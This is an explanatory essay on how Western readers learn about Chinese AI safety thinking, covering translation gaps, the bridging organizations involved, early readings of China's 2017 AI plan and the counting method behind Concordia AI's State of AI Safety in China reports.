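# How Chinese AI Safety Views Reach Western Readers: Concordia AI, Carnegie, Oxford and the Brookings–Tsinghua Dialogue

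## Who carries Chinese AI safety views to Western readers

Chinese officials, scholars and technology companies write a great deal about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), nearly all of it in Chinese. Western governments and researchers mostly learn about this writing through a small set of organizations that collect, translate and explain it. A *bridging organization* explains Chinese AI safety views to foreigners, or foreign views to China, and usually also brings experts from both sides together, in several cases for private talks. The best known are Concordia AI in Beijing, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington, two research groups at the University of Oxford, and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank that holds a long-running dialogue with Tsinghua University in Beijing.

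Their findings bear on a common argument in American politics and industry that China does not care about AI safety, so any restraint by the United States would only give China the lead. Brian Tse, who founded and runs Concordia AI, called this logic flawed in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, an opinion piece for Time. Whether he is right depends on Chinese documents that few people on either side can read.

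In those documents, *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese title about AI *anquan* may concern loss of control, stolen data or banned political speech. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The *party-state* is the Chinese Communist Party and the Chinese government taken as one system.

### Why so few officials read the originals

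Fewer Americans now learn about China by living there. *America's China Talent Challenge* (2026), by a working group of the U.S.-China Education Trust (USCET), estimates that fewer than 2,000 Americans a year study in China, most of them on short undergraduate programs, down from 11,000 in 2019. The U.S. government has closed or suspended the China side of several programs, including the Fulbright and Boren fellowships, and many students believe that time in China will keep them from getting a security clearance later. The group wants more exchange, and student numbers, though they have fallen steeply, measure reading ability only indirectly because many Americans learn Chinese in Taiwan. In Britain, Foreign Office minister Seema Malhotra told Parliament in a written answer, *China: Diplomatic Service* (2025), that the department's staff held almost 75 valid Mandarin passes at an advanced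 level or above. She added that this count excludes native speakers and people with outside qualifications.

Machine translation helps readers handle the volume of material, but it gives them only one version of each document. *Lost in translation*, a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, puts the output of the state news agency Xinhua at some 15,000 articles a day in 11 languages, more than any team of analysts could read. In *China x AI Reference list*, a reading guide for newcomers, Wagner, Siddiqui, Godek and colleagues (2025) warn that machine translation cannot show why a drafter picked a word with a history in Party ideology, and that official English versions sometimes differ from the Chinese in ways that matter. The Lowy commentary cites the researcher Sabine Mokry, who compared 91 Chinese foreign policy statements with their English translations. Where she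 found substantive differences, the Chinese version signaled more "illegitimate ambitions" 70% of the time. That figure covers only the differences, and foreign policy in general, so it gives no error rate for AI texts, but it is reason enough to distrust a reading based on the English alone.

The US government used to publish translations for the public. A writer in War on the Rocks, a defense policy outlet, argues that it should reopen public access to the service once called the Foreign Broadcast Information Service. The National Interest's *To Rescue China Policy, Knock Down Language Barriers* describes a bill for a federal translation center focused on China, which did not pass. That leaves the work to private organizations, and the originals have become harder to get. *China's Thickening Information Fog* (2024), an article on open-source intelligence, describes visa trouble for journalists,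 police investigations of private analysts and new limits on databases.

### The organizations

**Concordia AI** is a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore. It advises AI companies and policymakers, promotes international dialogue and publishes in English on Chinese AI safety, chiefly through a newsletter and a recurring survey. In *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI's Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024) reported having briefed over a dozen organizations, including Brookings and Google DeepMind, on the previous edition. The latest edition came out in July 2026, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

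**Carnegie's China AI Initiative** is part of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer direct the initiative, which uses Chinese-language sources, fieldwork and data, according to its *China AI Initiative* page. Its best-known work, such as *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023), explains how China makes binding AI rules. Singer also convenes unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts.

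At Oxford, the Oxford China Policy Lab produces research meant to reduce global risks from competition between the United States and China. Its director and co-founder, Kayla Blomquist, was once an American diplomat in China, according to her Oxford Internet Institute profile. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a separate group, has a research program on Chinese AI governance.

The **Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue** is a series of closed meetings on AI and national security, with Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) as the Chinese host. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes teams of national security technology experts meeting in neutral countries. Brookings and CISS had held 14 rounds since October 2019 by the time CISS published *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* in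 2026.

Two projects mainly publish translations. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, writes ChinAI, a newsletter of translated Chinese articles with his comments. DigiChina, at Stanford University, has published translations and analysis of Chinese technology policy since 2017. Its editor, Graham Webster, explains in a Q&A with the Stanford Cyber Policy Center that he wants English-language debate to rest on primary sources.

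Critics work from the same material. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, takes issue with Sheehan and Singer by name in the project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). Three writers at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) go further in *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* (2025), published on the institute's site, The Strategist. They argue that "AI safety" should cover protection from governments, and that the Chinese Communist Party already uses generative AI for repression.

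Several of the people who carry these views have ties to more than one of the organizations involved. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profiles of them, Singer also co-founded the Oxford China Policy Lab, and Kwan Yee Ng manages Concordia AI's part in unofficial dialogues. Both are affiliates of the initiative, and both are listed as contributors to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a multinational scientific review. The head of the American delegation to the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, a former under secretary of defense, told a Brookings (2025) audience that he also ran a program at Stanford. That program houses DigiChina. Gabriel Wagner, who helped compile the reading guide that recommends Concordia's reports under many headings, also writes Concordia's newsletter. These ties are not improper, and they are hardly surprising in a field with so few people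 who read Chinese. But when two of these organizations agree, it is worth checking whether they reached the conclusion separately.

### Who issues Chinese AI texts, and how much each one weighs

An English quotation introduced with "China says" may come from China's top leadership or from a professor's lecture. The table ranks the main types of text by formal authority.

| Type of text | Usual issuer | Force |
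|---|---|---|
| Party decision | Communist Party Central Committee | Sets direction for the whole party-state |
| Law | National People's Congress, the legislature | Binding; outranks all regulations |
| Administrative regulation or national plan | State Council, the cabinet | Regulations bind; plans steer ministries and local governments |
| Departmental regulation | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), often with ministries | Binding on companies |
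| Technical standard | TC260, a national standards committee | Often voluntary in form; regulators rely on it in reviews |
| Framework or roadmap | TC260 | Guidance; may preview standards |
| White paper or research report | CAICT and other state-affiliated think tanks | Advice |
| Expert draft, academic paper, company pledge | Universities, companies, industry alliances | No legal force |
| Personal speech or article | Individuals | Depends on the speaker's office |

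The CAC is the main regulator of online content and AI. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* summarizes one of its recent regulations, which forbids companies from offering minors virtual partners or virtual family members. A general AI law would rank above such rules. Two groups of Chinese scholars have each drafted one, but Wagner and colleagues stress that both drafts are unofficial, which readers can easily miss when an English headline mentions "China's draft AI law".

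TC260 formally belongs to the national standards administration, but Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, place it under the CAC, which guides its AI work. Its standards can matter more than their rank suggests, because a company must register a public chatbot with the CAC and, as Colville points out, meet the regulator's standards to do so. TC260 also issues the AI Safety Governance Framework, now in its third version. Sheehan and Singer call the second version nonbinding but expect parts of it to become standards. There is some evidence for this. Four months after the first version, TC260 released a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and ten days after the second, it invited organizations to help write a standard for grading AI risks.

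CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is a think tank and testing body under the industry ministry. Its papers are advice, though from people close to the government. In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, Ding translated a report whose four authors had ties to CAICT, an industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. Many of the experts foreigners meet come from universities and state-backed laboratories. Some of these experts also speak for the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, the Tsinghua dean Xue Lan presented CnAISDA as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

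Speeches rank last in the table only because most speakers hold no high office. A speech by Xi Jinping, who attended the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai for the first time in July 2026, outweighs any white paper. The place of publication also matters. Zhou, Ng and Tse noted that the computer scientist Gao Wen, who had briefed Xi on AI in 2018, wrote about the possible "extinction of humanity" in newspapers under the Central Party School and the Party's publicity department. The view was his own, but editors who answer to the Party agreed to print it.

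Rank matters most when the texts disagree. The second version of TC260's framework lists human control first in its appendix of principles for trustworthy AI. A report from a major state-affiliated think tank, summarized in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, rates loss of control over advanced AI as a medium-to-low priority, judging it possible but unlikely soon. An analyst could cite either document as "the Chinese view", though neither is binding.

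### Official talks, private talks and two ways of reading

Some of what Westerners know about Chinese thinking comes from conversation. *Track I* talks are official meetings between governments. Washington and Beijing held one on AI in May 2024 and then none for more than two years, although their leaders agreed in May 2026 to start again, as Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, recounts. *Track II* talks are unofficial meetings of experts and former officials. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of a typical one: four days in Beijing, off the record, with recommendations at the end. (Analysts speak of "Track 1.5" when serving officials join in.)

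Such talks let people try out ideas before governments commit to them, as Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) argues of its own dialogue. They also limit whose views are heard. Zhou, Ng and Tse counted eight Chinese–Western dialogues devoted to AI between 2022 and May 2024, only two of them mainly about the most advanced systems. Most participants were foreign policy or military experts, and few were scientists.

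An *engagement-oriented* analysis treats Chinese statements about AI risk as real enough to justify talks or cooperation. A *hawkish* analysis treats Chinese safety language mainly as a tool of political control, diplomacy or competition. Tse's article in Time is clearly engagement-oriented, while the ASPI piece leans hawkish. These labels fit arguments better than people. For example, Sheehan and Singer usually favor engagement, but they write that control of political content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules. Colville, their critic, thinks scientists and policymakers are right to seek dialogue on catastrophic risks.

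### How a Chinese text reaches a Western decision

Before a Chinese document can affect anything in London or Washington, someone has to select, translate and interpret it and publish the result, and someone else has to use it. Any of these steps can distort the document's meaning.

Censorship limits which Chinese texts translators can choose, and the preferences of foreign readers narrow the selection further. A writer in Lawfare, a national security law outlet, reports that Chinese authorities deleted the posts of Lao Dongyan, a Tsinghua law professor who criticized surveillance, and removed articles asking whether China was turning into an "AI island". Ding lets his subscribers vote on what he translates, and they chose the CAICT report over an article about people who resist AI.

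A safety pledge that 17 Chinese AI companies signed in December 2024 illustrates the later steps well. Its Chinese title promises AI *anquan*, which the official English text translates as "safety and security". Colville quotes Singer as finding "strong similarity" between Chinese and international thinking on safeguards against catastrophic risks. Colville compared the pledge with a CAC standard that ten of the signatories had helped write. The standard asks developers to test their models against at least 2,000 questions, and violations of "core socialist values" come first in its list of risks. He concluded that the signatories probably understood *anquan* primarily as political security. His comparison is a fair test of what companies must do at home, but it can't rule out that their engineers also worry about catastrophic risks. Some of his most striking examples, such as public art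 counted as potential terrorism, come from sample questions that their makers marketed as a supplement to the standard. By the ranking above, these questions are a weaker source than the standard itself.

A finding may lose most of its hedging by the time it reaches someone who uses it. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan 2024) has a subtitle that ties Beijing's concerns to geopolitical competition and technological advancement. An official who remembers only the title will miss that qualification. Colville quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, who wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Colville's article doesn't show where Clark got the idea, but his sentence leaves out which Chinese body issued a text, for whom, and with what force.

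## Early Western readings of China's AI plans, 2017 to 2019

On July 20, 2017, China's State Council released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, a national strategy for the years to 2030. A full English translation was public by August 1. The translators were Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre, Graham Webster, then at Yale Law School, Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Elsa Kania, an analyst of the Chinese military. Their text, DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), became a common source for American writing on Chinese AI. The US Air Force reposted it in the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *In Their Own Words* series. Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) pointed readers to it, as did Gregory Allen's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

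The plan sets three deadlines, each with goals for technology, industry and rules.

| Year | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First laws and regulations; ability to assess and control AI security |
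| 2030 | World-leading overall; "the world's primary AI innovation center" | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws, ethical norms and policies |

Ding compared the 2020 figure for the core industry with an outside estimate of about 15 billion yuan for 2017, which implied a tenfold increase in three years. He added that some English reports mistook these figures for market size. The figures measure gross output, which counts sales between companies as well as sales to final buyers.

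The plan also lists what China lacked, including original results in basic theory, high-end chips and enough top researchers. On safety, it orders a system of security monitoring and early warning, tests for AI products, and research into legal liability. It names "robot alienation" as a problem for international study without explaining the phrase. Other passages describe AI as "irreplaceable" in maintaining social stability and call for moving it quickly into national defense. Someone who quoted selectively could present the plan as an early safety policy or as a military build-up.

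The 2030 goal is less clear in Chinese than in English translation. The word translated as "primary" is *zhuyao* (主要), which means "main" or "major", and Chinese has no articles, so the phrase can also mean "a major AI innovation center". Kania's own report, published a few months after the translation, uses "premier". The Star Tribune, reviewing a book on the subject, later wrote that China had "announced ambitious plans to dominate AI by 2030". In either reading, China aims to reach world-leading levels, but leading alongside others is a different ambition from domination. Few readers of the English could have known that the phrase had a second reading.

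### How far along was China?

Some prominent Americans treated the plan as evidence of what China would soon be able to do. Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company and head of a Pentagon advisory board, cited it at a conference in late 2017. He guessed that China would reach about the American level within five years, according to the NZ Herald.

Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist who had run Google China and then ran the venture capital firm Sinovation, made the best-known case for a forecast of that kind. He was already making it in January 2017, before the plan existed, in *This is why China has the edge in Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2017). In December he and Triolo published a paper that Axios' *New paper* (2017) presented as news of a head-to-head race for dominance. His book *AI Superpowers* followed in 2018. According to Fortune's (2018) summary, Lee argued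 that AI had passed from an age of discovery, which rewards brilliant researchers, to an age of implementation, which needs competent engineers and a great deal of data, and that China had plenty of both.

Lee wrote largely from his own career. He had a close view of Chinese start-ups but also a stake in them, because his firm invested in the companies whose prospects he was describing. He said little about safety policy. An essay he wrote with Matt Sheehan, later of Carnegie, for the Hoover Institution (2018) leaves political, social and ethical questions "for future discussion". He also did not call for an arms race. The abstract of a talk he gave for O'Reilly in 2018 urges all countries to work together, and a reviewer in the Thinking Ahead Institute's *Book review* (2020) thought the book's bigger story was humans against AI.

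Lee's most repeated phrase was "China's Sputnik moment", which referred to May 2017, when AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie at the board game Go. The Asia Society introduced its excerpt from Lee by crediting the match with setting off Beijing's rush into AI, but the match came too late to have done so. Ding showed that a 2016 national plan already ranked AI sixth among 69 major tasks, and that in February 2017 the government had made it a "megaproject", a status that brings funding. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) pointed out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that Chinese technology giants had invested heavily well before any of this. AlphaGo did matter to Chinese officials. Two professors who advised on the 2017 plan also spoke of a Sputnik moment, but they meant the program's defeat of the Korean player Lee Sedol in March 2016.

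### Ding's index

Ding, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote his report to correct stories like this one. He drew on statistics, his own translations, and conversations with people who had consulted for Chinese companies and institutions. He disputed the beliefs that Chinese AI planning began with the 2017 plan, that it was entirely top-down, that China was winning an AI arms race, and that hardly anyone there discussed ethics or safety.

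He countered the second belief by describing a turf war among government agencies. A 2016 plan had put four agencies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, in charge of promoting AI. The 2017 plan gave the job to an office under the science ministry and left out the other three. Within months, 15 offices were involved in the work, and the industry ministry had issued its own action plan.

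To counter the third, he built the AI Potential Index, meant to estimate a country's share of the world's AI capabilities. He picked four drivers of AI development, found one or more measures for each, expressed each measure as a percentage of the world total, and averaged the results.

| Driver | What Ding measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Share of semiconductor production; funding for makers of one type of AI chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
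| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research | Number of AI experts; presentations at a leading conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | Number of AI companies; investment in 2012–2016; start-up funding in 2017 | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| **Index (average)** | | **17** | **33** |

China scored about half as high as the United States and led only in data. Baidu's chief operating officer had argued that data would outweigh everything else, and Ding used the index to test this claim. He calculated that data would have to count more than four times as much as each other driver for the two countries to draw level. Using his numbers, the multiple is about 5.2, which makes his case a little stronger. If data has weight *w* and the other drivers have weight 1, the totals are equal when 20*w* + 48.5 = 5.5*w* + 124.6.

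The score is fragile, and Ding called it a first cut. China's share of start-up funding was 48% in 2017 but only 11.3% the year before, and using the earlier figure lowers China's score from 17 to 14. The conference data, by contrast, understate China's position. They stop at 2015, when Americans gave more than twice as many presentations as Chinese researchers, but Kania reported that the two countries had about equal numbers of papers accepted at the same conference in 2017. The number of mobile phone users is a crude proxy for data. The index also has no military measures, so it can't show who was ahead in a literal arms race. Its lasting value was that it separated the drivers, which let readers see that China's weak point was chips.

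### Military AI and the fear of an arms race

In *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania (2017) examined Chinese military thinking about AI, drawing on Chinese press reports, official plans, technical papers, articles by military scholars, and conversations with academics from the People's Liberation Army (PLA). She found that PLA strategists expected a shift from "informatized" to "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI would matter as much as information technology did at the time. Some expected combat to become too fast for human thought to follow. She mainly argued that the United States must recognize the PLA as a "true peer competitor", although she also wrote that China still lagged in cutting-edge research.

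Kania had seen only limited discussion of law and ethics in PLA writings, and suspected that PLA commanders might be more willing than Americans to remove people from decisions. The limited discussion is weak evidence, since officers may discuss such things where foreigners can't read them. Her main worry about an arms race was that two militaries' systems might interact unexpectedly and escalate a crisis. She therefore recommended Track 1.5 or Track II talks, almost two years before Brookings and Tsinghua held their first round. She also acknowledged that the PLA appeared to have no formal AI strategy, that its officers probably disagreed with one another, and that her analysis was "necessarily somewhat speculative".

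In the second half of 2018, Allen made four trips to China for conferences and met diplomats, military researchers, think tank scholars and executives. He also relied on translations by Ding, Kania, Webster and others. He concluded that China's leaders considered AI vital to military and economic power and believed they had largely closed the gap with the United States, but knew they were behind in top talent, technical standards, software platforms and semiconductors.

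Allen also reported that Chinese officials were voicing fear of an AI arms race, which most American commentary had missed. Fu Ying, a senior legislator and former diplomat, told a Beijing forum that countries should "cooperate to preemptively prevent the threat of AI". A PLA scholar privately favored something like arms control but doubted that anyone could monitor it. CAICT urged the government in a white paper to avoid arms races. China was building and exporting armed drones at the time, but Allen did not think this proved the fears insincere, because countries have often lamented arms races while taking part in them. He thought the best evidence of insincerity was a 2018 position paper at the United Nations, in which China backed a ban on lethal autonomous weapons but defined them so narrowly that the ban would be useless.

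That is a fair way to weigh words against conduct. Allen was less careful about who was speaking. He cited a Tsinghua University study to show that China's leadership thought it had already reached the top tier in AI. For the view that military AI is inevitable, he relied heavily on Zeng Yi, an executive at a state arms manufacturer, who told a conference that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025. Zeng was describing the expectations of a company that sells weapons. Allen had better evidence in a speech by a general from the Central Military Commission, and he admitted at the outset that generalizing about China's leadership was bound to oversimplify.

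One of Allen's quotations changes the meaning of the 2017 plan. He wrote that the plan identifies AI as a "historic opportunity" for leapfrog technologies in national security, and his footnote supports this with a sentence containing an ellipsis. In DigiChina's translation of the full sentence, the omitted words include "serve economic and social development". Defense is one of several purposes, and the leap forward is in the nation's overall competitiveness.

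Early Western writers on AI safety outside the military drew on each other's work. Ding reported that only three of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who had signed an open letter against autonomous weapons worked at Chinese institutions, all at one university in Hong Kong. He thanked Brian Tse, later of Concordia AI, for his points on safety. Allen then cited Ding's figure when he suggested that Chinese researchers worried less than Western ones, though he cautioned that the evidence was limited. The figure counts signatures on a Western petition, which depend partly on who was asked to sign. Ding had also found livelier discussion in Chinese. A 2017 book by Tencent's research institute and CAICT scholars called for "strong regulations" on AI, and at its launch a law school dean and a legal scholar disagreed about how much to worry.

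### The 2019 principles

In June 2019 an expert committee set up by the science ministry and chaired by Xue Lan of Tsinghua published eight governance principles for "responsible AI". They include fairness, privacy, shared responsibility and keeping AI safe and controllable. The last is to continue research into the risks of more advanced future AI. DigiChina published an English version almost at once, with a title crediting a "Chinese expert group" rather than China.

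Readers abroad responded to the principles with both interest and suspicion. The principles overlapped a good deal with those that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, had adopted in May, which encouraged people who hoped for common ground. But when a Beijing research institute issued a similar set that same month, Will Knight asked in MIT Technology Review why Beijing suddenly cared about AI ethics. Both reactions were reasonable, because the principles were not binding and they arrived on the plan's schedule, which had called for the first ethical norms by 2020.

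### Which readings held up

The plan's timetable for regulation was a good guide to what followed. Binding rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022 and on generative AI in 2023, though China has not passed a general AI law. Analysts at Carnegie later developed a method for tracing such rules back to their origins.

Kania was right that "intelligentized" warfare was more than a fashion among military academics. Xi Jinping told the PLA to speed it up in his speech to the 2017 Party Congress, according to *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, was already more guarded about capability, writing of systems "described or advertised" as autonomous. Jacob Stokes, quoted in CNAS's *How AI is changing warfare* (2024), saw no meaningful AI-enabled autonomy in the PLA's weapons,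 a year before Zeng's deadline. The same article reports that many Chinese experts worry about "untrustworthy" AI, which counts against the idea that the military is eager to hand over control.

Allen's forecast that competition would center on semiconductors looks even more accurate. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, targeting the weakness that Ding's index had shown. Lee's claim that the age of discovery was over looks the least accurate. Almost exactly five years after Schmidt's forecast, an American company released ChatGPT, and Chinese companies spent the next year building their own versions.

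Military analysts have found it hard to stop reading China's AI plans as capabilities, partly because they have so little else to read. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025) found that nobody could accurately measure how far China's forces had adopted AI. The habit of treating one speaker as representative of the whole country has also survived, though it now often supports the opposite conclusion. In 2019 an arms executive's prediction was taken as evidence of what China's leaders wanted. Jack Clark's later remark about shared safety risks was reassuring, but it generalized just as broadly.

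## How Concordia AI compiles its State of AI Safety in China reports

Since 2023, Concordia AI's staff have collected Chinese regulations, standards, research papers, speeches and company statements, sorted them into largely the same categories each time, and published the results in English so that foreign readers don't have to generalize from one speaker. American commentators now cite the counts as evidence of how serious China is about AI safety, so Concordia's counting method matters.

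### The editions

Concordia published the first edition in October 2023, before Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where Tse shared it with other attendees. It ran to about 160 pages and covered domestic governance, international governance, technical research, expert views, company practice and public opinion. A forum post, *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023), reproduces the executive summary. According to the summary, China had powerful tools for regulating AI, including a registry of algorithms, but was not using them against *frontier* risks, meaning risks from the most advanced systems. At least 13 laboratories were doing notable safety research, and companies had taken a largely "passive approach" to governing frontier risks themselves.

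The second edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, 107 slides on the same six subjects, came out on May 14, 2024, the day of the first official US–China talks on AI. Zhou, Ng and Tse reported more safety research and more diplomacy than in 2023, but no new binding rules on frontier AI in the previous six months. In January 2025 Concordia published a shorter review of 2024 that updated every subject except public opinion, and another full edition followed later in 2025.

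Concordia AI released the 2026 edition on July 14, three days before the World AI Conference opened in Shanghai. Wagner, Erik Lindblad, Ng and Tse wrote the report, which covers July 2025 to June 2026, according to *Nathan Goes to China*, notes from the Cognitive Revolution podcast, whose host toured China that month. Readers can explore the report's database of papers and research groups on a companion website. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives the main figures. Concordia counted 57 frontier safety papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. It identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, and found that the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab had co-authored about one paper in ten.

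Between editions of the report, Concordia covers policy developments in its newsletter. The newsletter had just over 700 subscribers in May 2024, including AI companies, governments and think tanks, and reached its 31st regular issue in October 2026. In ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, Ding recommended it as a useful roundup. Over the past year, it has mostly reported increased government activity. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* described a burst of government warnings and standards after OpenClaw, an AI agent, became popular. It also reported that TC260 had set up an AI safety working group and that a state-backed testing institution had added frontier risks to its benchmark, a standard set of test questions. In September 2026, the newsletter reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the misuse of AI in biology.

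The reports use different sources for each subject. For policy, Concordia keeps a running list of Chinese governance documents. In *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk based on the report, Ng sorted these documents from binding regulations down to voluntary standards and local trials. For companies, the authors read the technical papers that accompany new models, along with corporate reports and executives' speeches. For public opinion, they had only poor polls. The single new poll in the spring 2024 edition found that 63% of respondents thought AI might lead to loss of control. Zhou, Ng and Tse pointed out that more than two-thirds of the respondents were under 35 and that none had been told what "loss of control" meant.

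### How the spring 2024 edition chose its papers

The research count has the most explicit method of any part of the report and is also the easiest to quote.

*State of AI Safety in China* follows the Bletchley summit in defining frontier AI as the most capable general-purpose models, plus specialized systems in dangerous fields such as bioengineering. This definition includes GPT-3.5 but excludes GPT-3 and the protein-folding program AlphaFold. The report also separates safety from security, although the Chinese term *anquan* covers both. It leaves out work on protecting a model's files, its data or the buildings that house it, but includes work on AI-assisted cyberattacks and on models that resist hostile inputs.

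Next they collected papers and preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from April 2023 to May 2024 that had a "substantial contribution from Chinese authors". Outside collaborators helped to curate the list. Zhou, Ng and Tse describe the search procedure in a guide in their public database, but the slides don't list the sites or keywords they used. They kept only papers about frontier models, and acknowledged that this excluded many safety papers on smaller ones. The rule especially affected *interpretability*, the study of how a model works inside, because researchers often do that work on small models. The edition reported that interpretability research was relatively lacking in China, and gave the filter as part of the reason.

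Concordia sorted what remained into research directions adapted from the American researcher Dan Hendrycks. The largest was *alignment*, which means shaping what a system tends to do so that it benefits people. Others covered testing models for dangerous abilities, robustness, and wider risks such as scientific misuse.

Using an American scheme makes the papers easy for American readers to place, but it also affects which papers turn up. The host of Cognitive Revolution went through a selection of Chinese papers and thought them nearly one-to-one counterparts of Western work. Some of that resemblance is real, since several of the papers cite or extend Western research directly. But searching for topics that Western safety researchers recognize will also turn up mostly papers that are familiar to them.

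Finally, Zhou, Ng and Tse identified the key groups. They called the last two or three people named on each paper "anchor authors", because senior researchers who guide a project are usually listed last. A group counted as a "key group" if at least one member had anchored three or more papers in the dataset. Eleven groups qualified. The first edition had listed 13 under a looser standard. Zhou, Ng and Tse dropped five of those for publishing too little, merged two at Tsinghua that had the same leader, and added four.

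This rule is clear enough for someone else to apply, which is not true of most writing on the subject, but it produces some odd results. A single professor with three papers counts as a key group, as does a team of thirty. Microsoft Research Asia counts as a Chinese group even though it is American-owned. A team at ByteDance also counts, although Concordia left ByteDance off its chart of cities because the ByteDance researchers had done the relevant work in the United States.

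To judge quality, Zhou, Ng and Tse checked whether each group's anchor authors had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a leading conference, or appeared on a Stanford list of the most-cited scientists. Eight of the 11 groups had someone who met at least one test. They called these measures incomplete and slow to catch up, but still concluded from them that the groups' future safety work was likely to be of high quality. The measures are weak support for that conclusion, because a professor may have earned the citations in computer vision ten years earlier.

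### What ninety papers can't show

The edition's headline figure was nearly 15 papers a month over six months, about two and a half times the rate of six a month over the previous seven months. That comes to about 90 papers in the later period and 42 in the earlier one, or some 130 in all.

That growth does not show that Chinese researchers had come to care more about safety relative to other topics. Showing that would require comparing the 90 papers with all the papers on large models that Chinese institutions published in those six months. To use invented totals, 90 papers would be 3% of 3,000 but only 1% of 9,000. The filter makes the problem worse because it admits mainly papers about large models, and research on large models was booming everywhere in the year after ChatGPT. The number of safety papers could have multiplied by two and a half while their share stayed flat or fell.

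Concordia's later counts continue the series.

| Period | Papers per month | Key groups |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months from April 2023 | 6 | 13 (October 2023, looser rule) |
| Six months to spring 2024 | Nearly 15 | 11 |
| 2024 as a whole | 18 | 24 |
| June 2025 (one month) | About 36 | |
| April 2026 (one month) | 57 | 28 |

The last two figures are for single months and the others are averages. Single months can be unusually high or low because researchers tend to post papers in bunches around conference deadlines. In its review of 2024, Concordia AI suggested that the number of groups rose from 11 to 24 because more researchers were making frontier safety their main focus, but the longer dataset may also have contributed. It covered about 20 months by then, instead of 13, and the review gives no time limit for the three papers a group needs. If Concordia counted over the whole dataset,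 some groups qualified simply because more time had passed.

None of these figures comes with a total for Chinese AI research. Concordia has calculated shares elsewhere, which are more informative than its raw counts. In the review of 2024, it used the programs of three large technology conferences to count sessions on AI safety or governance. At the World AI Conference, the share of forums on these topics rose from about 8% (10 of 133) in 2023 to 14% (15 of 107) in 2024. At the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing, none of the six AI forums in 2023 or the seven in 2024 covered them. Someone could calculate a similar share for papers by counting all Chinese work on large models in the same months, using the same rule about authors.

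There is also no comparison with other countries. The host of Cognitive Revolution guessed that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred safety papers a month. China's output would match the low end of that range but be several times smaller than the high end. He also said Chinese output had grown more than tenfold from "a couple of papers a month" in 2023. Concordia's published average for that year was six or seven a month, which makes the growth eight- or ninefold.

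Safety research output held steady through 2024, so Concordia wrote in January 2025 that interest in the field might have leveled off. Within 18 months, monthly output had tripled.

### Thin coverage and omissions

Several gaps in the reports come from a lack of information. Both early editions had a chapter on public opinion but warned readers not to rely on it, and the review of 2024 left the subject out. Concordia also gave up on describing companies' internal safety practices in that review because the companies disclosed so little, and it covered their public pledges instead. EconoTimes noted that the 2026 research figures measure publications, not funding or full-time jobs.

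For 2024, Concordia drew on four kinds of source that it considered influential with the government: big conferences, international dialogues, state media and CAICT's reports. From these it selected experts who had voiced concern about frontier risks. It acknowledged that others disagreed, and gave lack of space as a reason for leaving them out. The result is a useful guide to what worried Chinese experts think, but it doesn't show whether they are typical.

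Zhou, Ng and Tse excluded lethal autonomous weapons to concentrate on non-military risks. The reports mention military AI only in passing and don't assess how carefully the PLA handles it. They cite an engineer at a committee of the Central Military Commission who wrote that loss of control could threaten humanity's existence. The review of 2024 covers the agreement between Xi and President Biden to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons.

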